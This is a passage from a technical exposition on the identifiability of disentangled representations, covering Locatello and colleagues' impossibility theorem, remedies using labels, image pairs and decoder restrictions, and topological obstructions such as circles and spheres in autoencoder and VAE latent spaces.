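Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no prior with independent coordinates avoids the problem. If a latent vector z has at least two coordinates and a density of the form p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ), there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the range of z to itself such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. This dependence means that ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j.

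The proof builds f out of the rotated Gaussian:

1. Replace each zᵢ by uᵢ = Fᵢ(zᵢ), the probability of a value no greater than zᵢ. The uᵢ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each uᵢ by Φ⁻¹(uᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The result is a standard Gaussian vector.
3. Multiply this vector by an orthogonal matrix A with no zero entries. The result is still standard Gaussian, but each of its coordinates mixes all the old ones.
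4. Apply Φ and then Fᵢ⁻¹ to each coordinate, which restores the original distribution.

Only step 3 mixes the coordinates, because the other steps treat each one separately. A suitable A exists in any number of dimensions. Locatello and colleagues use A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector with no entry equal to 0 and no squared entry equal to ½.

Suppose position and size are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and A is the rotation by 45°. A mug with position 0.80 and size 0.50 then gets the value 0.72 on both new coordinates. If only its position changes, to 0.90, both new coordinates rise to 0.82. Over the whole data set, the new coordinates are independent and uniform, just like position and size.

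The map f is smooth inside the square, but it has no continuous extension to the boundary. As the position approaches 1 at any fixed size, both new coordinates approach 1, so the whole right-hand edge shrinks to a corner. Each corner expands into an edge. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it matters for one of the remedies.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Suppose a method finds a representation that separates the coordinates of z perfectly. The model with latent variables f(z) and decoder g∘f⁻¹ has the same p(x), but the representation mixes all of its coordinates. A method that receives only samples of x cannot distinguish the two models, so it must fail for at least one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, point out that this result holds even with infinite data, which guarantees success for some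 simple supervised methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen had reached a similar conclusion for nonlinear ICA in 1999. Locatello and colleagues describe their contribution as explicitly constructing two latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other.

The theorem doesn't show that a given method will fail on a given data set. Models that use z and f(z) fit the data equally well, but training may reach one much more easily than the other. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires both a model biased toward particular solutions and a data set for which those solutions are the true factors. If the data set doesn't match the bias, training could produce the same wrong axes every time.

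The theorem also does not apply when more is available than separate samples of x, such as labels or related pairs of images. It also assumes that the decoder can be any function. If the true decoder belongs to a restricted class, the rival's decoder g∘f⁻¹ may lie outside it. The theorem does not cover priors with dependent coordinates, but allowing dependence does not by itself single out the true factors. Simon and colleagues observe that when an arbitrary function may turn independent noise into dependent factors, there are even more ways to split the mapping from noise to x between that function and the decoder.

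In both examples f is a homeomorphism from the latent space to itself, so matching the latent space's topology to that of the data can't distinguish the original model from the alternative either.

### The experiment of 2019

In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods of the time found the right factors anyway. They trained β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and three related methods on seven image data sets with known factors: dSprites, three versions of it with added colour, noise or a painted background, and three sets of images of 3D objects. They ran each method on each data set with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates, so that differences in their scores would come from the objective, the regularisation strength or the seed.

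The choice of objective explained on average 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. The objective and its strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often beat one with a bad seed and a good setting, and no method was consistently the best. We would expect roughly this if the objective hardly distinguished between many sets of axes, but the experiment doesn't establish that cause, since training can also reach different solutions for other reasons.

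Choosing among the trained models was harder still. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the other quantities computable without labels showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried taking the setting that scored best in one case and using it in another. The table gives the share of trials in which such a setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model. Every trial used a new seed.

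| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Even in the best case, choosing with the true factors of the same data set does worse than choosing at random about one time in five. On a new data set without labels, the advantage over random choice nearly disappears.

Most of these methods penalise dependence between the coordinates of codes sampled from the encoder's distribution, but users normally take the mean of that distribution as the code. With stronger regularisation, the coordinates of the sampled codes became less correlated, as intended, but those of the means generally became more correlated. The exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the coordinates of the means.

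Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that higher disentanglement scores reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because few of their models had separated the factors well. Their 2020 commentary lists later work that found disentanglement useful for tasks such as fair classification and abstract visual reasoning. They also fixed the study's six regularisation strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with others. The results are convincing for the VAEs of 2018, but they don't establish what models with other restrictions or other data could do.

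The variation between seeds raises two questions that Nelson and colleagues separate in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026). Statistical identifiability is about whether equally good training runs end in the same representation. Structural identifiability is about whether the representation matches the factors of the process that generated the data. For example, principal component analysis returns the same directions every time if the variances along them differ, but those directions need not be factors. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a latent coordinate means what it seems to mean. Nelson and colleagues also give a structural result for encoder-decoder models that uses no labels, relying instead on inductive biases and an assumption about how the data arose.

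### Labels and pairs of images

One way to exclude the rotated model is to observe something besides the image. The identifiable VAE (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues uses an auxiliary variable a, which is a label or time index. Its prior is p(z|a), and its encoder receives both x and a. Earlier nonlinear ICA methods treated the observation as an exact function of z and trained on substitute tasks. The iVAE adds noise to this function, which allows training with the usual lower bound on the likelihood.

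*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises the conditions for such guarantees. The latent coordinates must be independent given a, and their distributions must change sufficiently with a. The iVAE also needs a prior from an exponential family, such as a Gaussian, and an injective decoder, which never maps different codes to the same image.

The rotated Gaussian shows what "sufficiently" has to mean. Suppose two people photograph the mug, and the label a records who took each picture. In the first person's pictures, position and size both have variance 1. The second person moves the mug more, so position has variance 4 while size still has variance 1. After a rotation by θ, the covariance of z′₁ and z′₂ in the second person's pictures is (4 − 1) sin θ cos θ, which is 1.5 at 45°. The iVAE's prior allows no such dependence, so θ must be a multiple of 90°, which only swaps or reverses the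 coordinates. If the second person had raised both variances to 4, the covariance would be zero at every angle, and the label would not rule out any rotations.

A nonlinear decoder allows many more equally good models than rotations alone produce, and labeling a coordinate as a semantic factor requires ruling those out too. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) cites a result by Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) that recovers the latent variables only up to a linear transformation. As with Wu's affine maps, interpreting individual coordinates as factors then requires further conditions.

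Pairs of images can also rule out the rotated axes without labels. Suppose both images in a pair show the mug at the same position, but its size differs by δ. After a 45° rotation, z′₁ differs by −δ/√2 and z′₂ by δ/√2. Both coordinates change, so a model that must keep one coordinate equal across the pair can't use the rotated axes.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved this in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020). If every pair shares the same set S of factors, the data are enough to separate the factors in S from the others, but the factors within each group may remain mixed. If S varies at random from pair to pair, single factors become separable. For example, if some pairs share size and angle while others share size and position, size is the only factor common to both sets. The shared factors don't need to be labeled, since the learner can infer them from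 the images.

This also shows that sharing more factors is not always better. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) applies the theorem to pairs of trajectories that share all d factors of a system and differ only in their starting conditions. It calls this the maximally shared case and claims identifiability up to the order and sign of the coordinates. That doesn't follow from the theorem, because two trajectories that share every factor also share every rotation of those factors. Such pairs can separate the factors from the starting conditions but not from one another.

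### Restrictions on the decoder

The other way is to rule out the rival's decoder g∘f⁻¹. Simon and colleagues cite an identifiability result of this kind by Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), who assumed that the decoder is a local isometry. This means that every small latent step changes the image by a distance equal to the step's length, whatever its direction and starting point, or equivalently that the decoder's Jacobian J satisfies JᵀJ = I. If two such decoders produce the same images, the map between their latent spaces preserves lengths, so it can only rotate, reflect and shift, which rules out all the nonlinear rivals. Linear ICA can then find the axes unless two or more factors are Gaussian, so a local isometry doesn't by itself exclude the rotated Gaussian.

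Even simple drawings violate the assumption. When an upright white square with a side of s pixels moves sideways by one pixel, 2s pixels change, s in front of the square and s behind it. A square with side 20 therefore changes twice as many pixels as a square with side 10, and relabelling position without taking size into account cannot make equal steps change the same number of pixels for both squares.

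The functional orthogonality of Simon and colleagues is a weaker condition, because the columns of J must be perpendicular but can have any lengths. The upright square meets this condition for position and size. Moving it adds white pixels on one side and removes them on the other, while enlarging it adds them on both sides, so the inner product of the two changes is zero.

Requiring J to have orthogonal columns excludes some rotations of a Gaussian but not others. If the squared column lengths are 8 and 2, as in an example from the previous section, a 45° rotation gives columns with inner product ±3, so the rotated decoder is excluded. If both squared lengths are 5, the inner product is 0 and the rotated decoder is still allowed. For this reason, Simon and colleagues' theorem for independent factors allows at most one Gaussian factor.

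Their theorem for dependent factors replaces independence with a condition on the range of the factors. After a relabelling of each coordinate, the range must be a box in which every combination of values can occur. The proof compares two models with the same p(x) through the map h from the codes of one to the codes of the other:

1. Because both decoders have perpendicular columns, the Jacobian of h is a diagonal matrix times an orthogonal matrix U times another diagonal matrix. U may vary from point to point.
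2. The map h extends smoothly to the boundary of the box, where it takes faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. This forces one column of U to lie along an axis on each face.
3. Along an edge, enough faces meet to fix every column, so U is a permutation matrix, apart from signs, and stays constant.
4. At a corner, U is therefore constant in the direction of every edge. Simon and colleagues assume that U has "no purely joint variation", meaning that if all its derivatives in single coordinates vanish at a point, so do all the mixed ones.
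5. The functions are real-analytic, so each equals its Taylor series near every point. With every derivative zero at one corner, U is the same permutation throughout the box, and h can only reorder and relabel the coordinates.

The map f from the uniform square fails at step 2 because it turns edges into corners. This is why the theorem does not contradict that of Locatello and colleagues.

Simon and colleagues tested their result on artificial data with 3, 6 or 9 factors. They used normalizing flows, invertible networks that compute the likelihood exactly, and trained 720 of them with and without a penalty for non-orthogonal columns. Although all the flows fitted the data about equally well, those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often came close to perfect recovery, whether or not the factors were independent. But the data came from decoders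 with orthogonal columns, so the test doesn't show how common such decoders are in nature.

Cunningham's Riemannian ICA gives up the global decoder altogether. It takes as given the density of the data and a metric, a rule for the length of a small step in any direction from any data point. Around a chosen image it uses normal coordinates, which describe a nearby image by the direction and length of the shortest path to it. These still leave a rotation at the chosen image undecided. To fix it, Cunningham computes

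D = ∇² log ρ − ⅓ Ric

where ρ is the density relative to the metric's own measure of volume, ∇² takes second derivatives and Ric, the Ricci curvature, corrects for the curvature of the space. The eigenvectors of D give axes along which the mixed second derivatives of the log density vanish in normal coordinates, as they would for independent factors. These axes are unique up to order and sign if the eigenvalues are distinct.

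On a flat plane with a standard Gaussian density, D = −I. Both eigenvalues are −1, so the method correctly finds no preferred axes. If the metric instead measures pixel distances, and a linear decoder has perpendicular columns with squared lengths 8 and 2, the data have variances 8 and 2 in those directions. The eigenvalues are then −1/8 and −1/2, so the axes are unique.

In experiments with about 32 sources on four kinds of space, including a sphere and a torus, Cunningham's Riemannian ICA recovered the sources with a mean correlation of 1.00. A standard linear ICA algorithm reached 0.99 on the torus when the data consisted of angles, but only 0.54 when they consisted of sines and cosines. But Riemannian ICA had the exact metric and density, and the sources were themselves normal coordinates around the chosen point. It failed when the samples lay too far from that point for it to invert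 the map from sources to data. Its guarantee is local and covers only second derivatives, so an axis found at one photograph may not continue as the same factor at another. The method also needs third derivatives of the network, which take too much computation for typical pretrained encoders.

### Do real data meet the assumptions?

A good fit can't confirm any of these assumptions. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* that one can rarely verify such assumptions in practice and that most of the guarantees break down under even mild violations. They find that, even without these assumptions, the latent variables that influence both of two groups of measurements remain separate from those that influence only one, as long as the decoder is smooth and injective and training favours sparse dependencies.

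That is useful when each measurement depends on only a few latent variables, as with sensors attached to different parts of a machine. It helps little with photographs of the mug. A latent variable counts as influencing a pixel if it does so in at least one state of the mug, and the mug can move almost anywhere in the picture. Position, size and angle therefore influence nearly every pixel, so comparing groups of pixels doesn't separate them.

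The assumptions about extra observations are easier to judge because they concern how someone collected the data. The photographer who lowers the camera near the middle of the table breaks the iVAE's condition, because position and size remain dependent within that person's pictures. Successive video frames are questionable as pairs, because usually everything changes a little between them. Pairs from a controlled experiment are more convincing, because the experimenter knows that only certain factors changed, but this requires people to have already decided what the factors are.

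The assumption of perpendicular columns is harder to defend for photographs. It fails even in dSprites for the tilted ellipse of the previous section, because horizontal and vertical steps are not perpendicular in pixel space. Simon and colleagues reply that orthogonality is a criterion for what should count as a concept, not a property to check in each data set. This is consistent, but the theorem then shows only that the model recovers factors that act in perpendicular directions. Whether a person would name the same factors remains an empirical question. Their condition on joint variation is even harder to justify, and it is hard to see how anyone would test it on real images.

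The requirement that every combination of factor values can occur is more plausible than independence. Simon and colleagues note that altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is possible. They add that the requirement applies to the underlying range of the factors, which a finite data set may not cover.

Even so, ordinary framing can violate it. In a picture 64 pixels wide, a mug 8 pixels wide fits completely if its centre is between 4 and 60. A mug 32 pixels wide fits only between 16 and 48. If every photograph shows the whole mug, the range of positions depends on size, so the possible pairs of size and position don't fill a rectangle. Measuring position as a fraction of the available range would restore the rectangle, but then enlarging the mug at a fixed fraction would also move it, and the two steps would no longer be perpendicular. If the mug can leave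 the frame, all pictures of the empty table look alike, so the decoder is no longer injective.

Several of the other results also assume a product-shaped range. If the coordinates are independent given a label, any value one coordinate takes with that label can occur with any value another takes with it. The rotated pairs in the example also require that size can change while position stays fixed. Simon and colleagues cover some other shapes, but only when the range is known in advance and the decoder preserves angles. Perfectly round ranges, such as discs and balls, remain ambiguous even then. Cunningham's local coordinates don't require a product-shaped range, but their guarantee is only local.

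A box is at least a reasonable approximation for position and size. But the mug's angle and size form a cylinder, whose edges are two closed circles, so it has no corner where Simon and colleagues' argument could start.

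## One rotating object: a circle does not fit on a line

If the mug stays in place and only turns, and its handle makes every angle look different, its photographs form a closed loop in pixel space. Although the angle alone determines each photograph, a continuous encoder with one latent coordinate must give at least two different angles the same code, because a circle is not homeomorphic to an interval. The severity of the problem depends on which angles share a code and how many photographs the decoder then reconstructs incorrectly.

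### Two opposite angles share a code

Let e(θ) be the code, a single real number, that a continuous encoder gives to the photograph at angle θ. Compare it with the code after half a turn:

d(θ) = e(θ) − e(θ + 180°)

Another half turn brings the mug back to θ, so the two codes swap places and d(θ + 180°) = −d(θ). If d(0°) is zero, the photographs at 0° and 180° share a code. Otherwise d has opposite signs at 0° and 180°, and because d is continuous, it must be zero at some angle θ* in between. The photographs at θ* and θ* + 180° then have the same code. By the same argument, there are always two opposite points on the equator with the same temperature.

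The decoder receives only the code, so it produces the same output for both photographs. To measure the error, replace the photographs by points x = (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle, where opposite points x and −x are a distance 2 apart. If the decoder returns p for their shared code, the triangle inequality gives

‖p − x‖ + ‖p + x‖ ≥ 2

At least one of these distances is 1 or more, so the squared error is at least 1 at one of the two points. This holds for any decoder, continuous or not, and for networks of any size. A decoder that always returns the centre of the circle has a squared error of exactly 1 everywhere, so no larger bound is possible. If the decoder reconstructs x exactly, its squared error at −x is 4. For photographs, by the same argument, the error at one of the two angles is at least half the pixel distance between the two views.

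Kvalheim and Sontag (2023), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, proved a related bound for any closed manifold, such as a circle, sphere or torus. If the code has as many numbers as the manifold has dimensions, the largest error is at least the manifold's reach. The reach is the largest r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. The unit circle has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle.

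The proof for a circle starts by assuming that every error is smaller than the reach. We could then slide each decoded point to the nearest point on the circle, and the original loop could deform, within the circle, into a loop that passes through the one-dimensional code. This is impossible because every loop on a line can shrink to a point, while a full turn of the circle can't. The proof requires a continuous decoder, and its bound can be weak. For example, a dent of radius 0.01 in the circle lowers the reach to 0.01, although opposite points are still almost 2 apart.

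### The Borsuk–Ulam theorem

The n-sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in n + 1 dimensions, so the circle is the 1-sphere and the surface of a ball is the 2-sphere. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem states that every continuous map from the n-sphere to n real numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same value. The proof above covers n = 1, and larger n requires more advanced topology. Opposite points are still 2 apart, so n latent numbers again leave a squared error of at least 1 somewhere on the n-sphere.

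*Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) uses the theorem to bound the error of any continuous summary of a history. It also notes that this is a worst-case bound, so a learned decoder can still do better on average over a restricted set of data.

Reconstruction errors are harder to avoid when the code has fewer numbers than the data have dimensions. In *Autoencoding Dynamics*, Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) fit a small sphere into an arbitrary patch of the data and apply Borsuk–Ulam to it. This shows that the worst error within each patch has a positive lower bound, whatever the encoder and decoder. If the mug can move, change its apparent size and turn, its photographs form a four-dimensional manifold, so three latent numbers must cause errors in every small range of positions, sizes and angles. Four latent numbers are enough for perfect reconstruction in principle,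 even though the angles form a circle. Two can give the position, and the other two can locate a point in a flat ring, where the point's direction from the centre gives the angle and its distance gives the apparent size, so neither of these two numbers is the angle or the size by itself.

### Why the average error can be tiny

An encoder can confine nearly all the error to a short arc. For example, the code can equal the angle from 0° to 360° − δ, then fall back to 0 at a constant rate over the remaining δ degrees, which keeps the encoder continuous. The decoder maps a code t to the point at angle t.

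Reconstruction is perfect except on the short arc, where the decoded point runs backwards around almost the whole circle while the true point moves only δ degrees. At a fraction s of the way through the arc, the two angles differ by 360° × s, so the squared error is 4 sin²(180° × s). This error rises from 0 to 4 in the middle of the arc and falls back to 0, with an average of 2. Since the arc covers δ/360 of the circle, the average over the whole circle is δ/180. Shrinking the arc from 10° to 1° reduces this average from 0.056 to 0.0056, but the maximum squared error remains 4.

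The training objective is an average, so it can be small despite this failure. More generally, Kvalheim and Sontag proved that if the code has at least as many numbers as the data manifold has dimensions, then for any error limit, some encoder and decoder stay below it outside an arbitrarily small region. That region can avoid any finite set of training images, so the obstruction may not affect the training error at all.

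A smaller bad region requires a steeper network. With δ = 1, the code changes 359 times as fast inside the arc as outside it. Suppose the reconstructed point never moves more than L times as fast as the original. The error then changes at a rate of at most L + 1. Since it is 1 at the worst point, it is at least ½ along an arc of length 1/(L + 1) around that point.

To see whether training finds such solutions, Kvalheim and Sontag trained a network with one latent number on two interlocking circles in three dimensions, with 500 points on each. In the run described in most detail, the network cut each circle at one place and laid it out on the line, and the errors were small except near the two cuts. Other runs gave different results. In one, the well-reconstructed part of the data was no longer in one piece in the latent space. The theorem guarantees that a good encoder exists, but training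 may not find it.

### What Batson and colleagues found on the circle

*Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (Batson, Haaf and colleagues, 2021) studies the circle because of a problem in particle physics. Physicists train an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder without noise or a KL term) on ordinary collisions and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of something unusual. This inference fails if topology forces large errors on ordinary data.

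For the circle, Batson and colleagues used a network with layers of 2, 64, 1, 64 and 2 units. The two inputs were the coordinates of a point, the middle unit was the code, and the 64-unit layers used tanh, a smooth step function. They trained the network by stochastic gradient descent for 20,000 passes through 1,000 equally spaced points, with the squared distance as the loss.

The encoder's output tracked the angle around most of the circle and then retraced its values within a short interval, much like the construction above. Near the centre of this interval, which Batson and colleagues call the break point, the loss was about 1,000 times that of a typical point. The decoder mapped neighbouring points there to places all around the circle. The training points were evenly spaced, so randomness in training determined where the break fell. When they trained on a sample with few points near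 a chosen angle, the break moved into the sparse region. A model of the mug would probably break in the same way at angles with few photographs.

The break also covered several training points, although in theory it could fit between two of them. It remained when Batson and colleagues made the network wider or deeper, replaced tanh, or used the Adam training algorithm, though some of these changes narrowed it. Longer training narrowed it only very slowly. Even with only 20 training points, the network could not reproduce them all after 100,000 passes. With 12 it could, but it reconstructed the rest of the circle poorly.

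Their explanation is that each hidden unit of the encoder responds to a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ plus a constant, and this sum usually crosses zero at two angles. A unit with a large outgoing weight therefore makes the code change steeply twice, where the encoder needs only one. Training cancels the unwanted change with a second unit of nearly opposite weight, but that unit's other zero leaves another steep change near the break point. The distance between the two remaining steep changes sets the width of the break, and closing that distance requires finely adjusting the weights.

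Batson and colleagues also found a single region of large error on higher-dimensional spheres, including the 4-sphere and 5-sphere, when the code had as many numbers as the sphere had dimensions. A much larger network doesn't avoid the problem. In *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*, Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues (2025) used an encoder with layers of up to 1,024 units and trained on 400,000 points from the 2-sphere. The model with two latent numbers still failed near one point, while a model with three fitted the whole sphere. They trained each model only once, but the theorem rules out complete success with two numbers in any run.

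### Adding latent dimensions

Kvalheim and Sontag state that a continuous encoder and decoder can reconstruct the data perfectly if and only if the latent space contains a homeomorphic copy of the data. A circle fits in a plane, so two latent numbers are enough to remove the obstruction.

Batson and colleagues' circle network reconstructed the circle almost perfectly when it had two latent numbers, but it had only learned to copy its input, which also consisted of two numbers. It reproduced points from the whole square around the circle about equally well, except near the corners, so it had learned nothing about which points belong to the data. Two latent numbers would still severely compress a photograph with thousands of pixels, so this copying is a problem mainly in toy examples.

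Having enough room also doesn't guarantee that training finds the right arrangement. Batson and colleagues tried three cases in which the latent space was smaller than the input but, in theory, large enough for perfect reconstruction:

- A trefoil knot is a circle tied into a knot in three dimensions. With two latent numbers, training got stuck with a code that crossed itself, and the largest errors occurred at the crossings. An extra loss term that pulled each code towards (cos θ, sin θ) greatly improved the reconstruction, but it required the true angles.
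- A torus in four dimensions fits into three latent numbers as the surface of a doughnut. A few runs found this arrangement, but more often the network pinched one of the two circles in two places.
- Orientations of a rigid object, written as nine numbers, fit into five latent numbers. The loss with five was about the same as with three.

Because the break falls at a different angle in each run, Batson and colleagues suggest training many networks and, for each image, using the reconstruction with the median loss. This could repair the reconstructions, but it would not give a single latent coordinate for the angle.

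### The cosine and sine

The usual workaround is to encode the angle as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), as the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues roughly did for the shapes in dSprites. This code is continuous, even at 0°, and gives every angle its own pair of values.

Neither number alone determines the angle, though. The cosine is the same at 53° and 307°, and the sine is the same at 53° and 127°. A latent traversal, which changes one number and holds the other fixed, doesn't turn the mug either. If the code starts at (0.6, 0.8), which is 53°, and only the second number is lowered, the next valid code is (0.6, −0.8), at 307°. Every point between them lies off the circle. Turning the mug requires changing both numbers together. The pair can therefore be a block of coordinates for one factor, but its members can't be read separately.

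The two numbers are also dependent, because their squares always add up to 1. If all angles are equally common, the average of cos θ × sin θ is zero, so the numbers are uncorrelated and a penalty on correlation alone would not detect the dependence. Their total correlation is positive, so FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize this code.

The Gaussian prior of a standard VAE doesn't match the code either. According to van Hulst and colleagues, such a VAE may arrange the codes for a periodic factor in a ring around the origin, although strong regularisation can collapse the ring. The prior is densest at the origin, where the ring has no codes. For a ring of radius 1, about 39% of samples from the prior fall inside it, and only about 12% fall within 0.1 of it.

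Some points inside the ring must decode to pictures that don't show the mug at any angle, such as a blend of two views. Shrinking the ring to its centre gives a continuous family of loops of decoded pictures, starting with one full turn of the mug and ending with a single picture. If every picture along the way showed the mug at some angle, a full turn could be shrunk to a point within the circle of photographs, which is impossible. New pictures generated from the prior will therefore include some such invalid pictures, even if the model reconstructs every real photograph perfectly.

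### A latent space that is itself a circle

Making the latent space a circle removes the empty centre. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) studies VAEs of this kind. The encoder computes a point y in the plane and divides it by its length, so the code z = y/‖y‖ lies on the unit circle. The prior is uniform on that circle.

Division by length is undefined at y = 0, and an encoder that matches the mug's angles correctly to the latent circle cannot avoid this problem on every possible image. Suppose it were continuous on all of them. If we fade all the photographs to the same uniform grey, the loop of codes would deform continuously from one full turn to a single point. Its winding number would then have to change from 1 or −1 to 0, which is impossible. Some faded image must therefore have no well-defined code. This does no harm if y stays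 away from zero on the real photographs.

A suitable encoder therefore exists, but training often fails to find it. Esmaeili and colleagues trained a VAE on 32 × 32 images of an L-shaped figure made of four squares, rotated through all angles. In two of the first three runs they show, the points y traced a figure of eight that passed very close to the origin.

This curve is roughly y(θ) = (cos θ sin θ, sin θ). As the figure turns from 0° to 180°, y traces the upper loop and the code moves anticlockwise from 45° to 135° on the latent circle. At 180° the curve passes through the origin, and the code jumps to 315°. During the second half turn, the code moves clockwise to 225° and then jumps back to 45°. Each half turn therefore fills one quarter of the latent circle, and the other two quarters stay empty.

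This solution has a low training loss because almost every image has its own code and only images near the two jumps are hard to reconstruct. To repair it, training would have to reverse the direction of one half. During the reversal, images at different angles would share codes, which would raise the reconstruction error.

### Why continuous training cannot remove these defects

If the codes change continuously during training and no two angles ever share a code, the order of any set of codes around the circle cannot change (Esmaeili and colleagues, Proposition 3.1).

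We write z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ for the codes of the images just after 0°, just before 180°, just after 180° and just before 360°. In the figure of eight, these codes lie at 45°, 135°, 315° and 225°, so their anticlockwise order is z₁, z₂, z₄, z₃. A homeomorphism would put them in the order z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄ or its reverse. Training can't change the order. If we measure the positions of the other three codes from z₄, two of them can swap places only if the difference between their positions changes sign. That difference would be zero at some moment, so the two images would share a code, which contradicts the assumption.

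The other defect is a wrong winding number, which Proposition 3.2 covers. The code traces a loop as the object makes one full turn, and if the encoder is a homeomorphism, that loop has winding number 1 or −1. *Topological degree as a discrete diagnostic for disentanglement* (2024) applies the same test to encoders onto spheres, using the degree, the higher-dimensional version of the winding number.

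If the winding number is 0, we can record the code as an ordinary number that returns to its starting value after a full turn. The proof at the start of this section then applies, and two opposite views share a code. If the winding number is 2, the code advances by 720° in one turn of the object. From any starting angle, the advances over the first and second half turns add up to 720°. By continuity, both advances are exactly 360° for some starting angle, so two opposite views again share a code. More generally, if the winding number is 2 or more in either direction, every code belongs to at least two angles.

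The winding number is a whole number, so it stays the same throughout training if the codes change continuously and y never reaches the origin (Proposition 3.2). A randomly initialised network can start with the wrong winding number, and training under these conditions would never correct it.

A figure of eight can still have the correct winding number. If it shifts slightly so that the origin lies inside its upper loop, the winding number is 1, because the lower loop no longer goes around the origin. In Esmaeili and colleagues' experiments on the L-shaped figure, 7 of 15 ordinary VAEs with β = 1 had a correct winding number, but all 15 had crossings.

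Neither proposition describes real training exactly. Gradient descent moves in steps, which can carry the curve across the origin, and networks can temporarily give two images the same code. Esmaeili and colleagues saw winding numbers change during training, and they explain why such changes become rarer. The loss depends only on the direction of y, so its gradient with respect to y is perpendicular to y. A step of length a along this gradient turns a vector of length r into one of length √(r² + a²), which is longer. Updates to the network's weights don't move y exactly along this gradient, but in the experiments the vectors kept growing, which made it harder for the curve to cross the origin.

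The barrier also depends on the latent space being a plane. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) explains that a loop in a plane can change its winding number only by passing through the core of the ring. With an additional latent coordinate, the loop can go around the core instead, but this takes up that coordinate. The paper also reports wrong winding numbers. The codes of a rotated digit 3 went around the ring twice, and symmetry alone can't explain this because the digit doesn't look the same after half a turn.

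### A remedy that lets codes jump

An ordinary VAE on a circle gives each image a distribution with one peak, and training can only slide that peak along the circle. Esmaeili and colleagues proposed the Group-Flow VAE (GF-VAE), which allows several peaks. Its encoder returns the parameters of a normalizing flow, which here turns a simple distribution on the circle into a more complicated one. The code is the location of the highest peak. As the parameters change smoothly, a second peak can become higher than the first, and the code then jumps across the circle without passing through the values in between. Both propositions assume that the codes move continuously, so they no longer apply. However, the code could also jump between two neighbouring images in the same way, so the final encoder isn't guaranteed to be continuous.

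The main experiments used images of the L-shaped figure, a teapot and an airplane, each rotated in the image plane. Esmaeili and colleagues trained every model with 15 random seeds. They moved through the angles in small steps, measured the relative change in the code at each step, and divided the largest change by the 90th percentile of the changes. They counted an encoder as homeomorphic if this ratio was below 10. The table gives the number of such encoders out of 15.

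| Model | L-shaped figure | Teapot | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE, β = 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| VAE, β = 4 | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| GF-VAE, β = 1 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| GF-VAE, β = 4 | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| GF-VAE, β = 4, rotation built into decoder | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| VAE trained with the true angles | 15 | 13 | 0 |

The flow helped most on the L-shaped figure, where it raised the number of successes at β = 4 from 2 to 9. On the teapot, the ordinary VAE with β = 4 did better than any GF-VAE. Esmaeili and colleagues attribute the general benefit of a higher β to the uniform prior, which encourages the codes to cover the whole circle. On the airplane, even training with the true angles never produced a continuous encoder, so a lack of information about the angle can't explain the failure.

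Models with better encoders did not always fit the images better. At β = 4 on the L-shaped figure, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 4.43 for the GF-VAE and 2.67 for the ordinary VAE. The count of homeomorphic encoders can also be too high, because an encoder that winds smoothly around the circle twice would pass the continuity test. On the teapot, 13 of the 15 GF-VAEs with rotation built into the decoder passed, but only 12 of the 15 had a correct winding number, so at least one encoder that passed was not a homeomorphism.

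Esmaeili and colleagues also trained models with two circular latent variables, which together form a torus, on images of the L-shaped figure with its orientation and colour each varying around a circle. The ordinary VAE succeeded in 1 of 15 runs and the GF-VAE in 7. A homeomorphism onto the torus still may not match orientation to one circle and colour to the other. To get this match, Esmaeili and colleagues had to add image sequences in which only the orientation or only the colour changed.

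## Points on a sphere: why latitude and longitude fail

Photographs of a paper cup in mid-air, all taken from the same distance, depend only on the direction in which the cup's open end points. The cup has no handle, so spinning it about its own axis doesn't change how it looks. If different directions give different photographs, the photographs form a copy of the sphere. A direction has two degrees of freedom, but no pair of numbers, including the usual latitude and longitude, can serve as two separate factors over the whole sphere.

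### Where longitude breaks down

Write φ for latitude and λ for longitude. The direction is then the unit vector

p = (cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

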